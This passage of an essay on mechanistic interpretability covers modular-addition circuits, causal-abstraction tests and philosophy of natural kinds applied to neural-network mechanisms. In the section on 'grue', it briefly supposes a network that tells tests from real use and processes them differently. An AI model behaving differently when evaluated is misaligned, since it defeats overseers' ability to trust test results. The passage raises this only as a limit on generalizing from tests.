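Knowing only that both networks add modulo 59 gives us no reason to expect weaker outputs on any of these pairs. If we also know that one network is a Pizza, we can expect its outputs to be weaker when the inputs are far apart on its circles, but we need its frequencies to tell which pairs those are. For example, a difference of 2 between the inputs barely weakens the output at frequency 1 but greatly weakens it at frequency 44, where the inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle.

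The right answer still scores highest in every row. For 53 + 24, the three-frequency Pizza gives the right answer, 18, a score of 0.91 and gives 22 a score of 0.66, while the Clock gives them 3 and 1.86. The right answer's lead over 22 is 1.14 in the Clock but only 0.24 in the Pizza, so a smaller disturbance could make the Pizza give the wrong answer.

### Two algorithms, with complications

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the output responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The responses are identical in a Pizza, where only the sum of the two points matters, and generally different in a Clock. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference accounts for most of the variation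 in the logit.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attention ("Pizza") | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention ("Clock") | 33.4% | 0.85 |

They also cut each network down to a single circle. The Pizza network got only 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. When they varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept, the results switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, though some networks in between may combine the two.

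These labels cover only part of what the networks learned. In the one-layer transformer group, 34% of networks met the strict criterion for circular representations, and Zhong and colleagues left the others for later study.

Further analysis of the Pizza's MLP block weakened the prediction about distant pairs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas to all the logits of a network with fixed attention. The Clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network could not use attention to multiply its inputs.

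The reason is that most neurons respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term proportional to

−cos(2πf(a − b)/n) · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

With f = 1, the first factor is about −0.98 for a difference of 2 and +1.00 for a difference of 29, so the extra term raises the right answer's score where the Pizza formula gives it a low one. If the term had an invented weight of 0.4, the right answer would score 0.60 for a difference of 2 and 0.43 for a difference of 29, instead of 0.99 and 0.03. The network would still favor close pairs, but far less than the Pizza formula predicts.

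This is consistent with the low distance irrelevance that Zhong and colleagues measured. Distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it can be low even when the logits of right answers hardly vary, as long as the variation follows a − b. To predict a failure, we also need to know the size of the effect.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (May 2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all follow one template, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

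The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of equally spaced numbers, and the two sets share only one number in that range. This works because 91 is 7 times 13. It can't work directly for 59, which is prime and so has no smaller factors to divide by.

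Networks can do something similar with sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. At frequency 17, adding 1 to a number moves its point 17/59 of a turn around the circle, so adding 7 moves it 119/59 of a turn, or two full turns plus 1/59. The neighbors of 18 are therefore 11 and 25. At frequency 3 they are 38 and 57, and at frequency 44 they are 14 and 22. Each circle alone barely separates 18 from its neighbors. But 22, which scores 0.99 at frequency 44, scores only 0.57 at frequency 17 and 0.29 at frequency 3, so when the scores are added, 18 has a much higher total.

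McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up Clock-style scores. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a 90% probability and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough for a lead of more than 0.5. Most of the networks Yip and colleagues trained used three to five frequencies.

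Although the template is abstract, it would not fit a network that had memorized a table of answers. The theorem also implies that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this growth across many values of n. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings (the learned vectors that represent the input numbers) use about n/2 frequencies.

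At this stage, McCracken and colleagues still described Clock and Pizza as very different circuits, comparing them to two programs that carry out the same search procedure with different data structures.

### A second look at the Clock networks

In December 2025, an overlapping group of researchers, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, went further and argued in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that networks with ordinary attention do not naturally learn the Clock.

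Their argument starts from the finding that the input to a typical neuron in the first MLP layer is close to

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed angles for that neuron. If φ = ψ, this equals

2 cos(πf(a − b)/n) · cos(πf(a + b)/n + φ)

which contains the Pizza's factor. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, if all the neurons at one frequency have matching angles, their joint activity lies on the same disc that averaging two points on a circle produces. If the angles are independent, the activity lies on a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. A Clock would instead put the activity on a circle, and under these assumptions it can't occur.

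They then downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs at one frequency, and the points formed a disc. Activity was strongest when a and b were close and fell as they moved apart. The same pattern appeared across hundreds of newly trained networks with either kind of attention. Networks that receive a and b through separate weights formed a torus instead, and their activity hardly depended on a − b.

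This is strong evidence that the Clock account misdescribed the first layer, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same throughout. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the older measures and compared the two attention types using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions match. The types differed by only 0.02 to 0.03 in where their neurons were most active, but by 0.775 in gradient symmetricity. The paper's main discussion describes the remaining difference as small, but its results table labels it "very strong". The researchers also found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention carry a term in a + b before the MLP block, so the attention does some of the multiplying that the Clock requires.

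Zhong and colleagues found that the final logits of the Clock network varied little with a − b, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found dependence on a − b mainly in the hidden neurons. Both findings can be right, because Yip and colleagues had already shown that a disc inside a network can produce nearly Clock-like logits. The shared disc alone therefore doesn't show that the "Clock" network must be weak on pairs 29 apart, since the layers after it also affect the output.

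### A change of grain or a correction

If two verdicts could both be true of the same weights, the later one describes the network at a different level of detail; otherwise, at least one of them is wrong.

"This network is a Pizza" and "this network follows the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" can both be true. The change between 2023 and May 2025 was therefore largely in the level of detail, and it doesn't imply that Zhong and colleagues made a mistake. In Pylyshyn's terms, the Clock and the Pizza take different steps if multiplication and absolute value are basic operations, but the same steps if the basic operation is "favor answers near the right one on this circle". Marr's levels don't settle whether the two are the same algorithm, because an algorithm can itself be described in more or less detail.

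The claims "the first layer receives the summed angle" and "the first layer receives a point on the disc" can't both be true of the same neurons. The December 2025 result corrects the earlier description at the same level of detail, at least for most neurons in the networks examined, and choosing a different level would not have made the earlier description correct.

In the December study, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also coarsen the description by counting the disc and the torus as versions of a single solution, since a disc is a flattened projection of a torus. They take this as support for universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar mechanisms. Their conclusion holds at that level of detail, but the classification groups networks whose activity depends on a − b with networks whose activity does not, so it is too coarse to predict which inputs are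 fragile.

### The dispute over permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. The network is given two of the 120 ways to reorder five items and has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one and then the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each of the two reorderings into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and looks for the answer whose matrix matches the product. The matrices come from irreducible representations, the building blocks of every way to write these reorderings as matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

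Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task with the same architecture and found neurons that track membership in cosets, such as the set of all 24 reorderings that send item 1 to position 5. Membership in enough of these sets identifies the answer. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a reordering is even or odd. They also showed that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication would also appear in a network that uses cosets, because a neuron that responds the same way to every member of a coset tends to correlate with particular representations.

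Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly. They found both properties in every network they examined. Neither group had worked out how the neurons combine to give the answer, and the two had proposed different algorithms for this. Their observations were compatible, but their claims about the whole procedure went beyond what they had observed.

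Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tested their own account with a program that uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running every input. On 100 networks, the program proved nothing from the coset account. From their own account, it proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, because the method may be too conservative, but many of the networks for which the proof failed did deviate from the account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) says this work unified the two older accounts, whereas Wu, Jaburi and colleagues call it a step in that direction.

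They also repeated Stander and colleagues' causal interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction as before. So even when an intervention's result matches an explanation's prediction, it may give little support to that explanation over its rivals.

### What each level predicts

If a network has learned a complete procedure for modular addition, it will correctly add pairs that were not in its training set, whether the procedure is a Clock, a Pizza or a torus-based one. This prediction is at the level of the abstract algorithm, so it requires evidence that the procedure controls the output and favors the correct answer by a large enough margin for every input pair, but not a neuron-by-neuron match between networks.

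*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses one base-10 addition mechanism for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. It argues that this is a reason to trust the model on unseen additions, provided that the model still uses the same circuit and the circuit still controls the output. A new phrasing, for example, could fail to activate the circuit even though the algorithm is sound.

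The algorithm level also supports some predictions about networks not yet trained. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in an idealized form of training, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, which for modular addition amounts to a single frequency. But Chughtai and colleagues found that the choice and number of representations a network learns vary with the random seed that sets its initial weights. They distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks have the same circuits, from weak universality, in which they share only the underlying principles, and their evidence favored the weak form. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the choice of representations as an open problem.

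That choice determines which inputs are fragile. Which pairs have the smallest lead depends on the frequencies, any compensating second frequencies and how the later layers combine them. Predicting errors under noise or rounding therefore requires the weights of the particular network, and anyone who retrains it with a new seed has to predict the errors again.

Damage and further training also depend on the implementation. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed only how the training signal was shared among neurons. Their checks found the same Fourier-based algorithm (one that represents numbers as angles on circles) in all the networks that learned the task. To measure how many neurons carried it, they took the total strength a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed

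effective number of neurons = (Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

Four equally strong neurons count as 4 effective neurons, but if two of them had no outgoing weight, the count would be 2. With ordinary training, the first layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256. When every neuron received a training signal of the same size, it had 254. Average accuracy on held-out pairs was similar, at 99.8% with ordinary training and 97.6% with equal-sized signals.

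The networks that spread the algorithm over more neurons were more robust to random deletion of neurons. The researchers could deliberately prune more neurons from the more concentrated networks, which also learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons they had barely used before. A developer who plans to compress a model or train it further can't predict these effects from the algorithm alone.

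## Testing whether a network implements a given algorithm

Researchers can test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, such as the Clock for modular addition, by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple model correctly describes a detailed one. If the test works, researchers can identify the mechanism M without knowing the network's outputs on new inputs.

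### Swapping one value in a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. The network's ordinary outputs can't show whether it uses this algorithm, because adding b and c first gives the same total.

An interchange intervention can help test whether a network implements an algorithm. It copies a variable's value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by first computing S, the sum of the first two. If the source is 5, 7, 4 and the base is 1, 2, 3, then S is 12 on the source. Inserting 12 for S in the base run changes the algorithm's output from 6 to 12 + 3 = 15.

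Suppose two networks each have two hidden neurons and output the sum of those neurons. In the left-first network, the neurons hold a + b and c. Copying the first neuron's value from the source run gives 12 + 3 = 15, as the algorithm predicts. In the right-first network, the neurons hold a and b + c. Copying the first neuron gives 5 + 5 = 10, and copying the second gives 1 + 11 = 12. Neither result is 15, so neither neuron plays the role of S.

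Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. "Run" gives the values of all the variables after the computation finishes. The map τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions. On the left side, we intervene on the network and then translate the result, while on the right side we translate the intervention and carry it out in the algorithm. For the left-first network, both sides give S = 12 and an output of 15. If the two sides agree for every intervention that ω covers, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

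Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neuron. Suppose a network has two neurons that mix the variables, h₁ = a + b + 3c and h₂ = a + b − c, and outputs half their sum, which is a + b + c. Copying either neuron alone from the source gives the wrong answer (12 or 10). But we can recover S = a + b as (h₁ + 3h₂)/4, and c as (h₁ − h₂)/4. We can then replace S with its source value, 12, keep c at 3, and convert back to neuron values. The neurons become 21 and 9, and the network outputs the correct answer, 15.

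Geiger and colleagues include this step in their definition. They define a network as implementing an algorithm, relative to a class of allowed maps, if some reversible map in that class re-describes the network's state so that each of the algorithm's variables matches a separate part of the new description. The map in the example is linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums.

Researchers usually don't know the right map, so they train one. In distributed alignment search, they adjust the map until swaps in the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They then try new swaps, and the share that gives the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The risk is that a sufficiently powerful map, trained to produce the algorithm's answers, might carry out the algorithm itself.

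### The triviality objection

Philosophers have raised a similar worry about physical objects. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that if we can pair physical states with computational states however we like, almost any object implements almost any computation. Suppose a rock passes through three different states as it warms in the sun, and a program passes through states A, B and A. If we label the rock's first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has apparently run the program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992 about a wall running a word processor.

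David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this pairing is too loose, because the labels fit only what the rock actually did. A real implementation must also match what the program would have done from other states. He added that a program's state usually has several parts. Each must correspond to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program's parts do.

A test of causal abstraction can be trivial if the map used to re-describe the network's state is flexible enough, even though causal abstraction seems to meet both demands. Interchange interventions test what would happen if a variable had a different value, and the definition assigns each variable its own part of the re-described state.

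### A nonlinear map for the wrong network

We can make the right-first network pass as left-first by adding a small multiple of b to its first neuron. Suppose the inputs are digits, the neurons hold a + b/100 and b + c, and the network rounds their sum to the nearest whole number, so the b/100 term never affects the answer. On the base input, the neurons hold 1.02 and 5. No linear map can find S, because any weighted sum of the neurons that leaves out c also leaves out nearly all of b.

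With a nonlinear map, we can take a from the whole-number part of the first neuron and b from its decimals, then subtract b from the second neuron to get c. We can then describe the state by S, a and c instead. To insert S = 12 into the base run, we keep a = 1 and c = 3, so b must be 11. Converting back gives neuron values of 1.11 and 14, which add up to 15.11, and the network rounds this to 15.

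The same procedure works for every pair of inputs, so the network passes the test perfectly even though only the map adds a and b.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such maps exist very generally. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so each layer retains all the information in the input.
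3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would lead to it.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in a compatible order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold and any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. This result covers only interventions that insert values some input could produce, but researchers normally use that kind.

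The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. A more important limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

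### Networks that pass without doing the task

Because of its fifth assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues studied those experimentally. For IOI, they used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. The algorithm outputs the second name if so and the first name otherwise. They trained maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

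With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The researchers could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the 31M and 70M models, which can't do indirect object identification (IOI) even after full training. The 410M model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. A linear map's score followed the model's own accuracy much more closely.

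In another task, a small network receives two pairs of items and must determine whether both pairs match or neither does. With the most complex maps, even random networks scored over 80% for an algorithm that compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. In trained networks, linear maps found the two pair comparisons much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones, while nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer. The choice of map therefore affects conclusions about both whether a network has a variable and where it stores it.

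Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use a known algorithm. Each network had to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each say whether two items match. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r", then combines them with "or". The other computes "p or r", then combines the result with q using "and". Linear maps scored almost perfectly for the algorithm that a network had learned, but only about 0.75 or 0.65 for the other. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly for both.

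Even the lower scores are above 0.5, roughly the score of a map that never changed the output. A researcher who tested only the wrong algorithm might take 0.75 as partial support for it.

Testing on entirely new names may catch false passes. In the main IOI experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used only new names in the test, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410M model. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

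### Reasons for restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. In their view, a network that meets the assumptions does implement every algorithm for its task in a minimal sense, because the map gives perfect control over the algorithm's variables. But they don't think every such implementation explains much. We usually want an explanation that also covers inputs we haven't observed, and possibly the system's behavior after further training.

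Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, answering yes to both "same, same" and "different, different". Suppose the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the two results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the pictures in one pair. That prediction holds only if the child's internal variable for "these two are the same" takes the right value for arrows, which a contrived map fitted to pictures gives us no reason to expect.

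Geiger and colleagues also remark that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn. This is true mainly of one algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item before doing anything else and scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues learned accurate maps for the other algorithms and for IOI, so we can't rely on the difficulty of learning maps to rule out false passes.

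Researchers usually allow only linear maps. This restriction can be justified without appealing to the conclusion we want about a particular network, which would be circular. Attention heads and MLP blocks start by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so a later component can easily use a variable that a linear map can find. If only a deep nonlinear map can extract a variable, the rest of the network may be unable to use it, as with the trace of b that disappears in rounding.

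However, this argument doesn't show that networks store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and the symbol's identity in the vector's direction. A linear restriction would miss these variables. Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a pretrained language model.

We can also choose a restriction by trying it on networks when we already know whether they implement the algorithm. Random networks are useful controls because they have learned no algorithm. Networks trained on a known algorithm are useful too, but Sutter and colleagues trained theirs to keep each variable in particular neurons, which makes simple maps likely to succeed. I would give more weight to controls that learned the algorithm without being trained to store its variables in particular places.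 If we fix the restriction using such controls and then apply it unchanged to a new network, it does not depend on the result we want for that network.

Linear maps may still perform part of the computation themselves. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. They leaned toward restricting the maps to linear ones for indirect object identification (IOI), but said they could not justify this formally.

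### Planted errors in known systems

Even with a suitable map, interchange intervention accuracy can miss errors in an explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty metrics on simulated systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. They wrote a correct high-level model and deliberately broken versions for each system. Causal metrics distinguished the correct models from the broken ones most reliably.

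They then planted six subtle errors in small artificial systems. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. It compares only outputs, so an intermediate variable can be wrong without affecting the score. Their own metric, the causal abstraction error, detected all six. It averages the disagreement between the two sides of the equation over randomly chosen interventions, and it can include intermediate variables. It also sometimes scrambles the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Without this scrambling, it missed two errors.

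The number-copying network's connection for the leftmost digit always carries 0 on inputs 0 to 7. Scrambling would sometimes put a 1 there and raise the output by 8, which would show that the three-connection circuit leaves out a connection that affects the output. But scrambling can also create states that no input would produce. In one of the six experiments, it made the correct explanation look worse and the planted error harder to detect.

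Méloux and colleagues also measured how many interventions it takes to detect a rare error. They compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and tested an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which has probability 1/ℓ in a list of ℓ numbers. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, detecting an error that occurs on a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p interventions, however large the network is. If the error occurs on one input in 1,000, about 3,000 random interventions give a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. More interventions don't help if the sampling never produces the inputs where the explanation is wrong.

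These tests do not solve the problem of flexible maps. The researchers built the correct maps by hand and acknowledge that a complicated enough map could still let a bad explanation pass.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

The tests described so far require a candidate algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to tell whether two networks share an algorithm without describing it. They call two interpretations equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure how far an implementation of one interpretation can be from the nearest implementation of the other.

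Nobody can list every implementation, so they estimate equivalence by sampling:

1. For each of the two networks, make variants by altering parts that don't affect its behavior on the task.
2. Check whether the network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activity into the other.
3. Repeat this n times in both directions, and let s be the number of times that the network's own variant is closer.
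4. Compute the score, called congruity, as 1 − |s/n − 1|.

With n = 100, there are 200 comparisons. If a network's own variant is closer in 100 of them, the networks are indistinguishable by this measure and congruity is 1. If it is closer in all 200, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count or find duplicates, and made 100 transformers from each. Congruity was high between transformers made from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting programs and the other two. Because the score reflects degrees of similarity, a researcher must still decide how similar two algorithms have to be to count as the same.

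On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one IOI circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. But models in one family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activity similar even if their algorithms differed. A stronger test would compare models from one family that are known to use different algorithms.

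Sun and Toneva also prove that equivalence needs a fixed level of detail. Suppose we call two networks equivalent whenever they match on at least one level. We can describe any network as a single step from input to output, and at that level all networks with the same outputs on the task are identical. Equivalence then just means having the same input-output behavior, so it can't distinguish the copying network from the remainder network on inputs 0 to 7.

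In their method, the researcher still sets the level of detail by choosing which parts to alter when making variants, and should state that choice along with the result.

### What a pass says about other inputs

Suppose a researcher trains a linear map on IOI sentences with one set of names, fixes it, and then tests it on 1,000 random swaps with new names. If every swap gives the output that the algorithm predicts, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of further swaps of this kind would fail. This supports predictions about other names drawn in the same way, provided that the map would not also pass on a random network. Passing a test on the training names would be poor evidence about new names, since random networks can pass that test.

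The pass would not show that the network implements the algorithm on every input, and claiming that it does would assume the prediction.

Passing the test also doesn't fully settle what the variable represents. In ordinary IOI sentences, only the giver is named twice, so a variable that records whether the giver was named first has the same value as one that records whether the repeated name came first. Swaps between such sentences can't distinguish the two variables. Their values can differ when a passage repeats both names, as in the passages that Wang and colleagues used to make GPT-2 small fail. A researcher could make a prediction about such a passage by applying the fixed map to the network's activity before it answers and checking whether the variable has the value that the algorithm requires.

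## Choosing the class of cases to generalize over

Even after confirming that a network is using mechanism M on a new input, a researcher must still generalize from the tested cases of M to predict the output. The tested cases all belong to the class of cases in which the network uses M, but they also all belong to many other classes, and generalizing over one of those could give a different prediction.

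### Green, grue and mechanisms

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that some classes don't support generalization. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, something is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and observed later. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit the hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue equally well, but the first implies that emeralds first examined after 2050 will be green, and the second that they will be blue. We nevertheless expect them to be green. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, because their observed cases support claims about unobserved ones.

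We can build a similar predicate for mechanisms. Let M* be at work on an input if M is at work and someone tested the input before the network's release, or if M is not at work and the input arrives after release. Suppose M was at work on 500 sentences tested before release, and the network gave the right name every time. Then M* was also at work on all 500. But if we projected M*, we would expect the right name on new sentences that the network processes without M, and the tests provide no evidence about those.

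We have reason to reject M* because the release date changes nothing inside the network. The same sentence passes through the same weights the day before and the day after. This reason would fail for a network that could tell tests from real use and processed them differently, but it is better than rejecting M* because its definition mentions a date. Goodman pointed out that whether a definition has to mention a date depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green".

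Some rival rules are harder to dismiss. The rule "output x mod 8" fits all the tests of the number-copying network on 0 to 7, and someone could easily build a network that follows it.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions. Willard Van Orman Quine argued that projectible words pick out kinds of similar things, and that natural selection gave us a useful sense of similarity. Neither answer helps much with neural networks, because researchers have used terms like "Name Mover Head" only since 2022, and our sense of similarity did not evolve for comparing patterns of activations.

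### When one kind is really two

Jade is closer to what could go wrong with a real mechanism, because "jade" is an ordinary word, not one invented to create a problem. It covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, imagines that people have seen millions of green jade samples, and then records show that every one was jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they should stop treating "jade is green" as well confirmed.

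*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) gives a medical version of Kim's argument. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, with no contrary cases. Each of these people also has "arthritis or lupus". If their cases supported the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, although the data include no one known to have lupus.

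Any class can be split in two. Emeralds, for example, are either African or non-African, yet we generalize from one group to the other. Kim replies that African and non-African emeralds are similar in the way that generalizing requires, while jadeite and nephrite are not. Many properties of a mineral depend on its microscopic structure, so a difference in structure is a reason for caution about generalizing from one mineral to another.

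How much caution a mixed class calls for depends on the prediction. Jade, for example, can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Jadeite is denser, so someone who has weighed only jadeite carvings will overestimate the weight of a nephrite one. But both minerals are much denser than water, so "jade" is a good class for predicting whether a carving will sink.

"Runs mechanism M" is like jade if the description of M covers two ways of working, the difference affects the outcome we want to predict, and we have tested only one of them. For example, "adds modulo 59" covers networks that are fragile on different sums, so we can't tell from testing one network where another will fail first. Kim also allows that a single system may have alternative mechanisms for the same state, so the problem can arise within one network. Language models seem to use several mechanisms for some tasks.

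A mixed class can still support a forecast if the tests are a random sample of it. If a geologist drew 1,000 pieces at random from all the world's jade and found them all green, this would be good evidence that nearly all jade is green, whichever mineral it is. The samples in Kim's story don't support such a generalization because they all came from one mineral.

### Fodor's defense of higher-level kinds

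The jade example is part of a larger dispute about whether sciences like psychology have kinds of their own. In *Special Sciences* (1974), Fodor opposed the view that all such sciences should eventually reduce to physics. He held that a psychological kind such as pain can appear in laws even though very different physical states realize it in different creatures. A mixed list of those states is not a kind in physics, so pain has no physical kind to reduce to.

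Kim turns this argument around. He argues that if pain occurs exactly when one of the states on the list occurs, and the list is too mixed to figure in laws, then pain shouldn't figure in laws either. Suppose we confirm that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This happens because of how human brains are wired, so we shouldn't expect it in Martians whose brains are wired differently. Kim concludes that psychology would break up into separate theories for different kinds of creature. Millikan (1999) similarly argues in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological words name multiply realized functions, human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences.

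Several philosophers think Kim went too far. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that multiple realization disqualifies psychological kinds. Block thinks that much of Fodor's position survives, and illustrates it with a computer. A bug in a program explains an error on every machine that runs the program, whatever its hardware. If vibration causes an error, the explanation lies in the hardware, and nobody could find the cause by looking at the program. We should generalize over machines with the same program to predict the first error, and over machines with the same hardware to predict the second.

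Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that the special sciences are full of reliable regularities, so very different physical mechanisms evidently do converge on the same higher-level behavior. He admitted that he had no idea why they do. Loewer examines this defense in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* (2009).

Training partly explains why neural networks with different internals behave alike on inputs similar to the training data, since it adjusts each network until it gives the right outputs on that data. This supports Fodor's view for familiar inputs. But training does little to make the networks agree on unfamiliar inputs, so Kim's worry still applies there, where predictions would be most useful. For instance, the small networks trained on parentheses almost always agreed on familiar strings but often differed on unfamiliar ones.

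### Kinds held together by a mechanism

To explain why some classes support generalization, Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps producing them together. He called such kinds homeostatic property clusters. Horses, for example, tend to have four legs, three gaits and a diet of plants, though a horse that loses a leg is still a horse. *Natural Kindness* (Slater, 2014) quotes Boyd as saying that the unity of the cluster is "mainly causal rather than conceptual".

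Diseases are a good example. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage myelin, the insulation around nerve fibers, which impairs the signals the fibers carry. De Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, points out that this one mechanism explains vision loss, lesions on brain scans and the benefit many patients get from drugs that suppress the immune system. A doctor who finds some of these can therefore expect others. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) applies the idea to mental illness and allows disorders to have both typical and marginal members.

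A circuit could support predictions in the same way. If GPT-2 small picks the right name by detecting which name occurs twice, that explains its success on ordinary sentences and its extra errors when both names are repeated. Someone who finds the same procedure in another model has a reason to expect the same pattern of success and error there.

On Boyd's view, scientists should split a kind when they find that two mechanisms underlie it, and lump two kinds together when they find that one mechanism underlies both. Neuroscientists split memory in this way after surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. He could no longer form new memories of facts and events but could still learn new skills, and researchers concluded that the two sorts of memory have different mechanisms and are different kinds. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and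 kind splitting*, used this example to explore the limits of inferring two kinds from two mechanisms.

### Where convention enters

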